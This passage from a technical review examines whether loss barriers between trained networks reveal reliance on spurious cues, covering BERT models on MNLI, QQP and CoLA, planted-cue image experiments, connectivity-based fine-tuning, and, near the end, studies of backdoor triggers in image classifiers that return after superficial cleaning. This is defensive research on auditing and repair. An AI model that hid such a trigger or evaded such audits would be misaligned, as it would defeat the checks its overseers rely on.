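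This reading is incomplete, because every pair on which the constituent heuristic gives the wrong answer also has full word overlap. A model that answered "yes" to full overlap would fail these pairs too, so the models in the smaller cluster must be doing something else as well. They may have learned to answer "no" when the premise contains particular words, such as "if" or "unless", which they could do while still ignoring word order. Juneja and colleagues do not test this, and the claim that one basin "behaves like a bag of words model" rests on the pattern of HANS scores.

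They considered whether the clusters instead differ in awareness of word position, which should show up in the subsequence heuristic. Models that do badly on the subsequence pairs tend to be in the smaller cluster, but the clusters are less distinct on these pairs than on pairs for the other two heuristics, so they rejected this explanation.

Most of the gap in MNLI accuracy between the clusters must come from examples without full word overlap. Their average accuracies are half a percentage point apart, or about 49 of the 9,815 validation examples, but the validation set probably contains only six or seven exceptions to the word-overlap rule. Word overlap is one difference between the basins, and a diagnostic set for it already existed.

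Juneja and colleagues also connected a word-matching model to a better one by a curved path along which the MNLI loss barely changed but the HANS-LO loss peaked. The region of low MNLI loss thus contains many networks that do badly on HANS. On straight lines between two word-matching models, by contrast, the HANS-LO loss fell towards the middle, so averaging two such models can produce one with a lower loss on shifted data than either, though accuracy did not consistently improve.

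### Duplicate questions

The QQP models also formed two clusters, and Juneja and colleagues regard cluster membership as highly predictive of performance on PAWS-QQP. The correlation between performance and cluster position is 0.64, nearly as high as on HANS-LO. But the clusters' average F1 scores differ very little, at 0.436 for the larger cluster and 0.424 for the smaller one. The best model in the smaller cluster is only 0.6 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average.

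It is not even clear that the higher score means less word matching. Consider a model that answers "paraphrase" for every pair. If 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases, 31.3% of its answers are right and it finds every paraphrase, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2\times0.313\times1}{0.313+1}\approx0.48$$

A model that always answers "yes" would get a higher F1 score on PAWS-QQP than the average of either cluster. The 677 evaluation pairs may contain a different share of paraphrases from the whole set, but this model would still match the larger cluster if the share were only 28%. PAWS-QQP consists of questions with the same words in a different order, so a pure word matcher would answer "yes" to almost all of it and get about the same score. The F1 scores therefore cannot establish which cluster depends more on word overlap. Accuracy on the non-paraphrases alone, the equivalent of HANS-LO, would be more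 informative.

Ordinary fine-tuning also led to separate basins on a second task, QQP. These basins differ far more clearly in performance on QQP itself than on PAWS-QQP. The best model in the smaller cluster is five standard deviations below the larger cluster's average F1 on QQP. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristic that PAWS targets may not be what distinguishes these basins.

### One outlier among the acceptability models

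On CoLA, 47 of the 48 models formed one basin, and the remaining model accounted for all the substantial gaps. That model had average performance on sentences from the training sources but did better than every other model on sentences from new sources, with an MCC of 0.576 against an average of 0.537.

If a model's basin had nothing to do with its performance, a lone outlier would still have a 1 in 48 chance of being the best model, so this evidence is suggestive but weak. The choice of setup also matters. Juneja and colleagues trained the CoLA models with a different script from the others because its default settings produced more pronounced barriers, and they think a second cluster probably appeared by chance.

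On MNLI, the models outside the main basin did worst on shifted data, but on CoLA the one model outside it did best. Being outside the main basin does not by itself indicate reliance on a spurious cue, so anyone using the test has to find out how the models in each basin behave.

### Is in-distribution accuracy enough?

Models that do better on ordinary data often do better on shifted data too, so the clusters might just separate better-trained models from worse ones and have little to do with heuristics. The figures give this explanation considerable support. On MNLI, the two clusters' average accuracies are 2.5 standard deviations apart on ordinary data and 1.9 on HANS-LO. Cluster position correlates with accuracy at 0.74 on ordinary data and 0.67 on HANS-LO. On QQP the correlations differ more, at 0.86 for ordinary F1 and 0.64 for PAWS-QQP.

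Juneja and colleagues give three replies:

- All twelve models in the smaller MNLI cluster are at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS-LO, but only 1 standard deviation below it on MNLI. The clusters are therefore more cleanly separated on shifted data. This is a weak argument, because the comparison of averages points the other way.
- Models that avoid the constituent heuristic tend to have lower accuracy on MNLI. If one basin simply contained better models, they should do better on all the diagnostic sets, and they do not. This is a better argument, because general quality cannot easily explain an advantage that reverses from one heuristic to another.
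- The CoLA outlier is 2.6 standard deviations above the average on new sources but ordinary on the training sources. (Their text puts the latter difference at 0.6 standard deviations, but the averages in their table give 0.06.) This is the clearest separation between the two kinds of performance, but it is one model.

They also note that they measured ordinary accuracy and the convexity gaps on the same validation set, because the official test labels are not public. Some of the agreement between the two could come from peculiarities of that set.

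A more direct test would be to compare models with the same MNLI accuracy and see whether their basin still predicts their HANS-LO score. Juneja and colleagues do not report one, but the hundred models and their weights are public, so it would be easy to run. Until someone runs it, it is reasonable to believe, mainly because of the constituent result, that the basins carry some information about heuristics beyond general quality, but not to estimate how much.

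### Simpler measurements of the same models

Juneja and colleagues tried several alternatives to the convexity gap on the same models. For each one except sharpness, they clustered the models by that measurement and then correlated cluster position with performance on the diagnostic set.

| Measurement | Correlation with HANS-LO accuracy | Correlation with PAWS-QQP F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity gap, validation loss | 0.67 | 0.64 |
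| Convexity gap, training loss | 0.70 | not reported |
| Area under the loss curve | 0.67 | not reported |
| Euclidean distance | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Barrier height | 0.49 | not reported |
| Sharpness | 0.24 | not reported |

Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when one makes small changes to a single model's weights. Its correlation with HANS-LO accuracy is 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance, so the gaps between models do not just measure how steep the loss is around each one. Sharpness is a natural alternative explanation because some researchers believe that models in wide, flat regions of low loss generalize better, and a very narrow region could also make barriers look higher.

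Juneja and colleagues report a correlation of −0.49 for plain barrier height, noticeably worse than for the convexity gap. This matters for the test in general because most other studies of linear connectivity use barrier height. The humps between these BERT models are apparently often like the one in the worked example, which barrier height misses because the loss first falls on the way out from each model. The area under the loss curve, measured from its lowest point, matches the convexity gap's correlation, but the blocks in its heat map are much less crisp. Juneja and colleagues devised the convexity gap and compared it with the alternatives on the same models, so its advantage could be partly luck and needs confirming on models that weren't used to choose it.

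The most serious competitor to the convexity gap is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two models in weight space. It requires only the weights, without data or loss measurements. It does slightly worse than the convexity gap on HANS-LO and much better on PAWS-QQP, although, as explained above, a higher score there may not mean a better heuristic. Juneja and colleagues accept that distance may matter most, and that the basins may only push models further apart.

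Juneja and colleagues answer the most extreme version of this idea, in which all the models lie around the edge of one symmetrical hump. The distance between two models would then determine the gap between them, whichever clusters they came from. Instead, distance increases faster with the gap within a cluster than between clusters. This makes it unlikely that the gap is just distance in another form, but it does not show that the gap is a better guide to heuristics than distance is. Juneja and colleagues also say that there is no stark division between pairs within clusters and pairs across them, so a single measured gap between a suspect and one reference model would often be ambiguous. Both of the studies that proposed the test explain it in terms of loss barriers. If distance works as well, the BERT evidence supports that explanation less than it first appears to.

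### Training loss and earlier checkpoints

On MNLI, the convexity gap predicts HANS-LO accuracy at least as well when computed from the training loss (0.70) as from the validation loss (0.67), so an investigator with the training data and a population of models would not need to set aside labelled examples for the test.

Juneja and colleagues also asked whether the word-matching models might only need more training. They compared checkpoints of the QQP models at 15,000 steps, 25,000 steps and the end of training (34,110 steps). Some models in the smaller cluster that were near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, while models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. The researchers conclude that basins trap training runs, and that it may be possible to predict a model's final heuristic early in training.

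The result supports the trapping claim better than it supports the prediction. The earliest checkpoint comes 44% of the way through training, after more than one full pass through the data, so it is not very early. BERT's standard fine-tuning recipe also lowers the learning rate steadily towards zero, so models would tend to settle near where they already were even without a barrier to stop them. Because this experiment used QQP, the prediction concerns basins whose link with word matching is doubtful. Nobody has reported the same measurement for the MNLI models, where the link is much stronger.

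### A second look at the same hundred models

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication that trains new classifiers and checks whether their basins match their heuristics. The closest study is *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey et al., 2023). It took the ten models with the highest HANS-LO scores and the ten with the lowest from the original hundred, and compared them using two methods that do not involve straight lines in weight space.

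The simpler method is stitching, which attaches the later layers of one model to the early layers of another and measures the combined network's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data. If the two models represent sentences in the same way at that point, the combined network should work about as well as either. Brown and colleagues stitched all 190 pairs. When they joined the models at an early layer, accuracy hardly fell for any pair. When they joined them after more than three quarters of the layers, accuracy still hardly fell for pairs from the same group but fell significantly for pairs from different groups. Centered kernel alignment, which compares the statistics of two models' internal representations on the same inputs, also distinguished the groups only in the late layers.

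A different measurement, again using only in-distribution data, also separates the models with good and bad HANS-LO scores, which supports the MNLI finding. The difference appears in roughly the last three of BERT's twelve layers. The models seem to process sentences similarly up to that point and then differ in how they turn the result into an answer.

The support is limited because Brown and colleagues reused the same hundred models and selected only those with the most extreme HANS-LO scores. Leaving out the eighty models in between makes any difference easier to see, and they did not try to sort models into groups without knowing the scores. If the match between basins and heuristics was an accident of those particular training runs, their study would reproduce it.

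## Experiments with planted cues

Researchers can only infer from HANS scores which heuristic each BERT model follows. When they plant a cue by deliberately adding a spurious feature to the training data, they know what the cue is. They can also make it so easy that a network will almost certainly learn it, and they can produce copies of any test image with the cue removed or changed.

Two studies of small image classifiers used planted cues to examine weight space. Lubana and colleagues (ICML 2023) measured paths between models. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, looked mainly at the region around each model.

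### Boxes and clothing

Lubana and colleagues planted cues in three sets of images:

- CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They added a box of 3×3 pixels, in a place that depends on the label.
- CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so each label is a two-digit number. The colour of the box gives the first digit and its place gives the second.
- Dominoes joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images that also has ten classes. All aeroplanes might come with T-shirts, for example.

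The experiments varied the share of training images that contain the cue, a box, and left the rest without it. The box therefore never appears with the wrong label, so nothing in these images penalizes a network for relying on it. In MNLI, by contrast, word overlap sometimes appears with the wrong answer, which somewhat discourages a network from relying on it.

They then made four versions of the test images. The table gives the accuracy that two ideal classifiers would have on CIFAR-10, where guessing is right 10% of the time.

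| Test version | What the image contains | Classifier that uses only the box | Classifier that ignores the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cue | The photograph and the right box | about 100% | its usual accuracy |
| No cue | The photograph alone | about 10% | its usual accuracy |
| Randomized cue | The photograph and a box in a random place | about 10% | its usual accuracy |
| Randomized image | The right box on a random photograph | about 100% | about 10% |

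Real networks can come very close to this. A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, was trained on only 2,500 CIFAR-10 images without boxes. It scored 47.4% with the cue, 47.5% without it, 47.5% with a random cue and 9.7% on randomized images.

The same experiment on Dominoes gave a less clear result. The network scored 48.5% without the clothing pictures and 31% with them, whether or not the clothing matched the label. It clearly did not use the clothing to find the label, but an unfamiliar picture next to the photograph still disrupted it. Under a strict reading of Lubana and colleagues' definition, this network is therefore not invariant to the cue.

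### Straight and curved paths

For the main comparison, Lubana and colleagues trained one network on images with the cue and another on the original images. They did this for two convolutional classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-13. Randomizing the cue greatly reduced the accuracy of the network trained with it but left the other network's accuracy unchanged, so the two relied on different features.

They looked for two kinds of path between the networks. The curved kind has the form

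$$\gamma(t)=\theta_{12}+(1-t)^2(\theta_1-\theta_{12})+t^2(\theta_2-\theta_{12})$$

The path starts at one network, $\theta_1$, when $t=0$ and ends at the other, $\theta_2$, when $t=1$. A third set of weights, $\theta_{12}$, pulls it away from the straight line. To find $\theta_{12}$, they repeatedly picked a random point on the curve and adjusted $\theta_{12}$ to lower the loss there. Curves with no barrier existed for networks that relied on different features. But a curve that they had fitted to one version of the images did not keep its low loss on the others.

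Straight lines between the two networks always had a barrier. Lubana and colleagues then used the activation-matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues to reorder the cue-reliant network's units, one layer at a time, to match the other network's outputs, but the barrier remained. They report the same pattern for all three datasets and both types of network.

This experiment starts with two networks known to rely on different cues and finds a barrier between them. It therefore supports the converse of Conjecture 1 (that different cues lead to a barrier), not the conjecture itself. A test of the conjecture would have to start with two networks that rely on the same features and check that no barrier separates them.

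### Cue or training data?

Besides the cue, the two networks differ in their training images, and they come from separate training runs, which usually have a barrier between them before alignment. Only the barrier that remains after alignment could be informative, and to interpret it we need to know how large the barrier is between two aligned ResNet-18s that rely on the same features.

Lubana and colleagues do not report that comparison for separately trained ResNet-18 or VGG-13 networks. Their separately trained same-feature pairs all come from the synthetic experiment with one hidden layer. One of those pairs is exactly the right control. The network trained on both the simple and the complex attribute and the one trained on the simple attribute alone had different training data but relied on the same attribute, and no barrier separated them. It is unclear whether this carries over to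 deeper networks, because Entezari and colleagues found that barriers between independently trained networks grow with depth. (Lubana and colleagues also fine-tuned cue-reliant ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on clean images. When a low learning rate left the reliance on the cue intact, no barrier separated the two versions of the network. But the second version started from the first one's weights, so these pairs do not show how much barrier to expect between separate runs.)

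Different training data can produce a barrier without any planted cue. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, split CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit set MNIST into random halves with equal numbers of each label. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, each on a different half, and matched the order of the labels in every batch. With batches of 32 images, every type of network with more than one hidden layer had a barrier or a large drop in accuracy along the line, or both.

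Hepburn and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the data, such as one half having more of a certain animal breed or background. But random halves of one dataset differ only by chance, so the shift must be slight. Larger batches or a lower learning rate made the barriers smaller and eventually removed them. This suggests the barriers depend on training noise as well as on what the networks learn.

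The two halves may have taught the networks slightly different features, which could reconcile the barrier with Conjecture 1. But if any barrier can be attributed to some unidentified difference in features, the conjecture becomes very hard to refute and less useful to an auditor, who wants to know about one particular cue.

There is also some evidence that networks trained on different data are harder to align. In *Toward Data Efficient Model Merging between Different Datasets without Performance Degradation*, Yamada, Yamashita and colleagues (2023) trained one network on MNIST and another on rotated MNIST digits. They aligned the two networks by their weights, then averaged them. On a mixture of both kinds of digits, the averaged network's accuracy fell steadily as the rotation angle increased, from 98.5% with no rotation to 70.9% at 90 degrees.

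These figures overstate the barrier as defined here, because Yamada and colleagues do not subtract the losses of the two original networks, each of which does badly on the other's digits. On a divided version of CIFAR-10, they used data to search directly for the ordering with the lowest loss, which raised the averaged network's accuracy by 31% compared with matching the weights alone. Activation matching also uses data, but it does not minimize the loss along the line, so a better search might lower the barrier that Lubana and colleagues found.

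A better-controlled experiment would take little compute. One could train several ResNet-18s with the box and several without it, align every pair in the same way, and compare the barriers within each group with those between the groups. Training two networks on separate halves of the data, both with the box, would show how much of the barrier comes from training on different images.

Newer planted-cue studies do not appear to have tested connectivity. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) plants shortcuts in the training data of three types of network and tests them on images with and without the shortcut. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varies the probability that an image's texture matches its label. Both measure reliance on the cue only by behaviour. The second design would be useful in a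 connectivity test because its cue is sometimes wrong, as real cues are.

### Which images reveal the barrier

The height of a barrier depends on the images used to measure the loss. Suppose that on images with the box, the cue-reliant network has a loss of 0.01, the clean network 0.3, and the network halfway between them 2.0. The endpoints average 0.155, so the loss at the midpoint is about 1.8 above their average. Now suppose that on images without the box, the cue-reliant network's loss is 4.0 and the other two losses stay the same. The endpoints then average 2.15, which is higher than the loss at the midpoint, so there is no barrier there.

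The test therefore needs images on which both networks do well, which here means images with the cue. These are in-distribution for the suspect model, so an auditor can use the developer's validation set, or a fresh sample from the same source, without knowing what the cue is. Images collected elsewhere may well lack the cue. The suspect model would do badly on them, which would reveal the problem without the need to measure a barrier.

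The reference model is harder to get. Lubana and colleagues trained theirs on images without the cue, but an auditor with enough labelled images of that kind can test the suspect model on them directly. In this form, the comparison saves work only if someone else has trained the clean reference model and shares its weights but not its data.

Detecting a barrier can also depend on whether the images come from the training set or the test set. Hepburn and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on the same CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights. On the training images, there was a clear barrier between the networks, and accuracy fell by about 80% along the line connecting them. On test images, the loss along the same line was flat, so an auditor with only test data would have missed the barrier. The networks had overfitted, so their test loss was already high, and averaging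 their weights partly offset this.

### Several cues that work equally well

In Lubana and colleagues' data, the box is much easier to learn than the objects in the photographs. Scimeca and colleagues instead asked which cue a network learns when several predict the label perfectly. They call their method WCST-ML, after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how well people switch between rules for sorting cards.

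In a simple version of these experiments, every training image with label 1 shows a small red square, every image with label 2 a medium-sized green triangle, and every image with label 3 a large blue ellipse. A network could label all of these images correctly using only size, colour or shape. The test images mix the cues. For a small blue triangle, the answer 1 means the network uses size, 2 means shape and 3 means colour.

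Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network, a fully connected one, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer, ten times each. On simple drawn shapes, all three relied far more on colour than on any other cue. The fully connected network and the transformer used almost nothing else, while ResNet20 also used scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. None of these cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue.

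The researchers explain this order by the complexity of the cues. They trained ResNet20s of different widths on each cue and recorded how many parameters a network needed to learn the labels with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The network's preferences follow the same order, which fits the simplicity bias that Theorem 1 assumes.

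They also tried to estimate how much of weight space belongs to each cue. Since ordinary training nearly always leads to colour, they obtained networks that use the other cues by training on data in which only the chosen cue predicted the label. They then made two measurements:

- **Perturbation.** They moved each network's weights a random distance and trained it again for 50 epochs. Networks that started near a colour solution returned to colour even from far away. Those that started near a solution for another cue shifted towards colour as the distance grew. The distance that a solution could withstand was greatest for colour, then shape, scale and orientation, which is almost the order of preference, with shape and scale reversed.
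- **Curved paths.** They found curves between pairs of networks along which the loss on the original training data stayed near zero. The cue usually changed once, and quickly. On the curve from colour to orientation, the networks relied on colour until close to the orientation end.

Scimeca and colleagues conclude that solutions that rely on simple cues fill far more of weight space. The perturbation results support this better than the curves do, because one curve between two points reveals little about volume in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

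The curved paths show that low training loss alone does not reliably show which cue a network uses, because a network can move along them from relying on orientation to relying on colour without any rise in that loss. These networks would be well suited to testing straight paths, since they all fit the same data and their cues differ greatly in complexity, but Scimeca and colleagues measured only curved ones.

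### Could one model reveal its cue?

If solutions for simple cues lie in wider, flatter regions, an auditor might be able to recognize a shortcut from the loss around a single model, without a reference model. Scimeca and colleagues found some support for this by plotting the loss on the original training data around several ResNet20s as they moved the weights in two random directions. The colour solutions lay in wide, flat regions and the orientation solutions in narrow valleys. The ethnicity solutions also lay in flatter regions than the age solutions, but the difference was smaller.

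Their numerical check is less encouraging, because flatness did not reliably follow the networks' order of preference even with planted cues. They moved each network a small distance in 100 random directions and calculated the average rise in loss. On the drawn shapes, the loss rose quickly around the orientation solutions and more smoothly around the others. On faces, it rose most steeply around the gender solutions, although the networks prefer gender to age.

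A larger problem is that flatness seems to reflect how simple a function is, which is not the same as whether it is a shortcut. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the volume of weight space around a network in which its outputs stay nearly the same. They start at the trained weights, move in random directions until the outputs have changed by a set amount, and calculate the volume from the distances. This requires inputs but no labels. Overfitted networks that generalize badly had smaller volumes, which Scherlis and Belrose take to mean that they have learned something more complex. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also found smaller volumes in networks trained with extra mislabelled images, even when these equalled only about 3% of the original training set.

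Networks that generalize badly can therefore have either a small or a large volume. A network that has memorized wrong labels has a small volume because it has learned something complicated. A network that has learned a simple rule should have a large volume, whether the rule is a spurious shortcut or happens to be correct. If colour were the proper feature and shape the spurious cue, the flatter solution would be the better one.

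*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested sharpness in larger models. These were several kinds of transformer, including BERT models trained on MNLI, and the measure of sharpness does not change when the weights are rescaled. Overall, sharpness predicted generalization poorly and depended more on training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, the sharper models did better on shifted data. This would be expected if flat regions often contain shortcuts, but the study did not test that explanation. Sharpness also only weakly predicted HANS-LO accuracy among the hundred BERT models.

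A single volume also doesn't show whether a model relies on a shortcut. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a particular language model with 31 million parameters, or one that behaves almost identically, is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. To interpret that number, an auditor would have to compare it with the volumes of other models that have the same design and training settings and whose cues are already known, so this method still needs reference models.

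## Whether a barrier shows that a cue has been removed

A developer who discovers that a model relies on a spurious cue will often fine-tune it (train it further) on data without the cue. The old model is then a convenient reference, because the developer has its weights and knows that it uses the cue. Fine-tuning also starts from the old model's weights, so the units of the two models should still be in matching order. The developer may want to conclude that the new model no longer uses the cue if a barrier appears between the two, and that it still does if none appears.

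Even if Conjecture 1 is true, a barrier does not show whether the new model has stopped using the cue or started using it differently.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on images with planted cues, then fine-tuned each one for 100 epochs on the original images, which have no cue. They tried several initial learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights) and divided the rate by ten at epochs 40 and 80. After reordering the units, they measured accuracy along the straight line between each network's weights before and after fine-tuning.

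Fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate produced no barrier on images with the cue. The networks before and after fine-tuning also responded similarly when the researchers removed or scrambled the cue, so fine-tuning had not changed what the network relied on. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network ignored the cue. A barrier also appeared, even at a small learning rate, if every image in the first round of training had the cue. This network had learned to ignore the photographs, so it had to learn a new way of classifying images.

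Gentle fine-tuning probably fails because training on clean images never penalizes a network for using the cue. If some of the original training images lacked the box, the network has already learned something about the photographs. It can reduce its loss on clean images by learning more about them, without unlearning the box.

Connectivity and behaviour changed together in these experiments, as the detector requires, but the learning rate could have caused both changes. A large rate moves the weights further, and lowering the rate also shrank the barriers that Hepburn and colleagues measured. A useful control would be to fine-tune at a large learning rate on images that still have the box. If a barrier appeared between two networks that both used the box, it would only show that the weights had moved a long way. Lubana and colleagues do not report this control, but their result for the perfectly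 predictive cue partly makes up for its absence, because a barrier appeared there even at a small learning rate.

A large learning rate is also a poor remedy when clean data are scarce. Lubana and colleagues found that, with only 2,500 clean images, it made the network ignore the cue but left it with poor accuracy on ordinary images. They explain that fine-tuning at such a rate is almost the same as training a network from scratch.

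### Training a network to have a barrier

Lubana and colleagues then asked whether they could remove a cue by deliberately moving the network away from the old one's basin. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), needs the original training images $\mathcal D_C$, many of which have the cue, and a small set of clean images $\mathcal D_{NC}$. It minimizes the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\mathcal D_{NC};\theta),y\big)+\mathcal L_B+\tfrac1K\mathcal L_I$$

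Here $\theta$ stands for the new weights, $y$ for the correct labels and $K$ for the number of classes. The first term, the cross-entropy loss on the clean images, keeps the network accurate.

The second term is the barrier loss:

$$\mathcal L_B=\mathbb E_t\,\Big|\,1-\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\mathcal D_C;(1-t)\theta+t\theta_C),y\big)\Big|$$

The old weights $\theta_C$ stay fixed. At each step, the method picks a random point on the straight line between the new and old weights, measures the loss there on the original training images, and adjusts $\theta$ to bring that loss closer to 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 37%. Without a target, the method could keep raising the loss forever, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. A point close to the old weights barely moves when $\theta$ changes, so it contributes little to the adjustment. At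 $t=0.9$, for example, it contributes a tenth of the gradient at that point.

The third term, the invariance loss, compares the network's internal representations of images with and without the cue. For each class $k$, it takes the average output of the network's second-to-last layer over the original training images of that class and the average over the clean ones. It then penalizes the squared distance between the two averages:

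$$\mathcal L_I=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big\|\,\mathbb E_{x\in\mathcal D_C^k}f_r(x;\theta)-\mathbb E_{\tilde x\in\mathcal D_{NC}^k}f_r(\tilde x;\theta)\Big\|^2$$

The function $f_r$ gives the output of that layer. Because the term uses averages, it does not require two versions of the same image.

To test the method, Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 47,500 images and fine-tuned it on the remaining 2,500, which they had kept clean. The table shows test accuracy (in percent) on CIFAR-10 when 80% of the original training images had the box.

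| Fine-tuning method | No box | Right box | Random box | Right box on a random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| New last layer only | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| New last layer, then the whole network | 64.4 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 48.0 |
| CBFT | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| CBFT without the barrier loss | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |
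| CBFT without the invariance loss | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.7 |

On images without the box, ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate does slightly better than CBFT, so a developer who tested only on clean images would choose it. But that network still relies heavily on the box. Its accuracy falls from 97.7% to 37.6% when the box is in a random place, and it predicts the class the box indicates on 63.6% of images where the photograph is random. The CBFT network's accuracy is about 70% regardless of the box, and it predicts the box's class on 9.7% of images with random photographs, which is about chance.

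After ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate, networks that had seen more boxes in the first round relied on them less. The fine-tuned network followed the box on 83.4% of random photographs when 60% of the original images had boxes, and on 46.6% when 90% did. This fits the explanation for the perfectly predictive cue, in which a network that has learned less about the photographs has to change more to classify clean images. At the small rate, the networks followed the box on about 90% of random photographs in every case.

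CBFT did not always remove the cue. On CIFAR-100, the colour and position of a box together gave the label, and 90% of the original images had boxes. The CBFT network scored 28.5% without the box and 72.9% with it. On random photographs with a box, it predicted the box's label 46.0% of the time, where chance would be 1%. Lubana and colleagues describe the representations CBFT produces as completely invariant to the cue, which is true of their CIFAR-10 results but not of these.

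### What the barrier loss does on its own

The last two rows of the table come from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what it contributes. On CIFAR-10, the barrier loss accounts for nearly all of the method's effect. With the invariance loss alone, the network still gains about 18 points from the right box, although it relies on the box much less than an ordinary fine-tuned network does.

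In Dominoes, the cue is a picture of clothing joined to the photograph. When 80% of the original training images had clothing, using the barrier loss alone produced a network that scored 71.3% without clothing but only 20.1% with the right clothing. Lubana and colleagues conclude that the network had become anti-correlated with the cue, treating the clothing as evidence against the right class. A network can therefore produce a barrier without learning to ignore the cue.

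The other scores suggest a somewhat different explanation, that any clothing at all disrupted the network. If the network had only avoided the class that the clothing indicated, random clothing should have done little harm, because it would have indicated a wrong class nine times out of ten. But the network scored 22.2% with random clothing, almost as low as with the right clothing. The evidence of avoidance is slight. With the right clothing on a random photograph, the network scored 6.9%, where guessing would give 10%.

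The barrier loss may explain the disruption. The method draws $t$ from a bell curve centred on 0.5 and cut off at 0 and 1, which is so wide that values near 0 are about 60% as likely as values near 0.5. At $t=0$, the point on the line is the new network itself, so the barrier loss also pushes the new network directly towards a loss of about 1 on images with clothing. The network can easily reach that loss by doing badly on all such images.

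Under either explanation, the network trained without the invariance loss differs from the old one, and the clothing still strongly affects its answers. A barrier is evidence that two networks differ, but a developer needs images with and without the cue to find out how they differ. Training directly for a barrier also makes it weaker evidence, since the barrier will then tend to appear whether or not the network has stopped using the cue.

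### Hidden cues that return

A backdoor is a spurious cue that someone deliberately hides in the training data. The model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the cue (the trigger) appears, and behaves normally otherwise. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) investigated whether methods for cleaning such models have lasting effects. They tested five methods on image classifiers, including pruning, several kinds of fine-tuning on clean images, and a method that reconstructs the trigger and trains against the reconstruction.

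On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, all five methods reduced the share of images on which the trigger worked from 96–100% to under 6%. But a brief period of further training brought the behaviour back in most of the cleaned models. In this setting, the trigger then worked on 55% to 100% of images, depending on the type of backdoor and the cleaning method. After the same further training, the trigger worked on at most about 8% of images in a model that never had a backdoor. The cleaned models must therefore have kept much of what they had learned about the trigger.

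The only cleaning method that reliably prevented the relapse was one Min and colleagues call exact purification. It fine-tunes the model on images that contain the real trigger but have their correct labels. Unlike fine-tuning on clean images, this penalizes the model whenever it follows the trigger. After further training, the trigger worked on at most 5% of images in the same setting. Exact purification is impractical because the developer must already know the trigger.

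Min and colleagues then drew a straight line from the compromised model to each cleaned one and reported large error barriers along these lines. They concluded that the compromised and cleaned models lie in separate basins. Most of the cleaned models still relapsed, so the barriers alone did not indicate lasting removal.

They measured this error on images containing the trigger, counting each image on which the trigger failed as an error. The error is therefore close to 0% at the compromised end of the line and close to 100% at the cleaned end, so it must rise in between. A steady rise would not count as a barrier, because barrier height is measured from the weighted average of the errors at the two ends.

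The curves in this experiment rose above that average by different amounts. With exact purification, the trigger almost never worked until the compromised model contributed more than 80% of the weights. The weighted average at that point is about 20%, so the error exceeds it by almost 80 percentage points. With the other methods, the trigger began to work on more than 20% of images once the compromised model contributed more than about half of the weights, so the error at the halfway point is about 30 points above the average. Both cases show a barrier, but the lasting repair differs from the temporary ones in how much the compromised model must contribute before the trigger works again.

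That measurement requires images with the trigger, and a developer who had those could test the model directly. On clean images, such as those in an ordinary validation set, Min and colleagues found almost no barrier between compromised and cleaned models. A developer using only clean images would therefore find the models connected, even though the compromised model almost always follows the trigger and the cleaned one almost never does. This could be a reliable sign of superficial cleaning only if lasting repairs did produce a barrier on clean images. Min and colleagues describe almost no barrier across the various cleaning methods and do not report an exception for exact purification.

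They also found a consistently high error, without barriers, between the model from exact purification and the other cleaned models, and inferred that all of these share a basin. This is weak evidence that the models are similar. The trigger would fail on almost any network without the backdoor, so a high error along the line shows only that the trigger fails there. The models also differ in an important way, since only the one from exact purification resists relapse.

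### Moving further from the compromised model

If the relapse happens because the cleaned models stay too close to the compromised one, pushing them further along the line should help. Min and colleagues tested this with path-aware minimization (PAM). At each training step, PAM moves temporarily from the current weights towards the compromised model, computes the weight update there, and applies it to the current weights. PAM trains on clean images and on correctly labelled images with a reconstructed trigger, so it doesn't need the real trigger.

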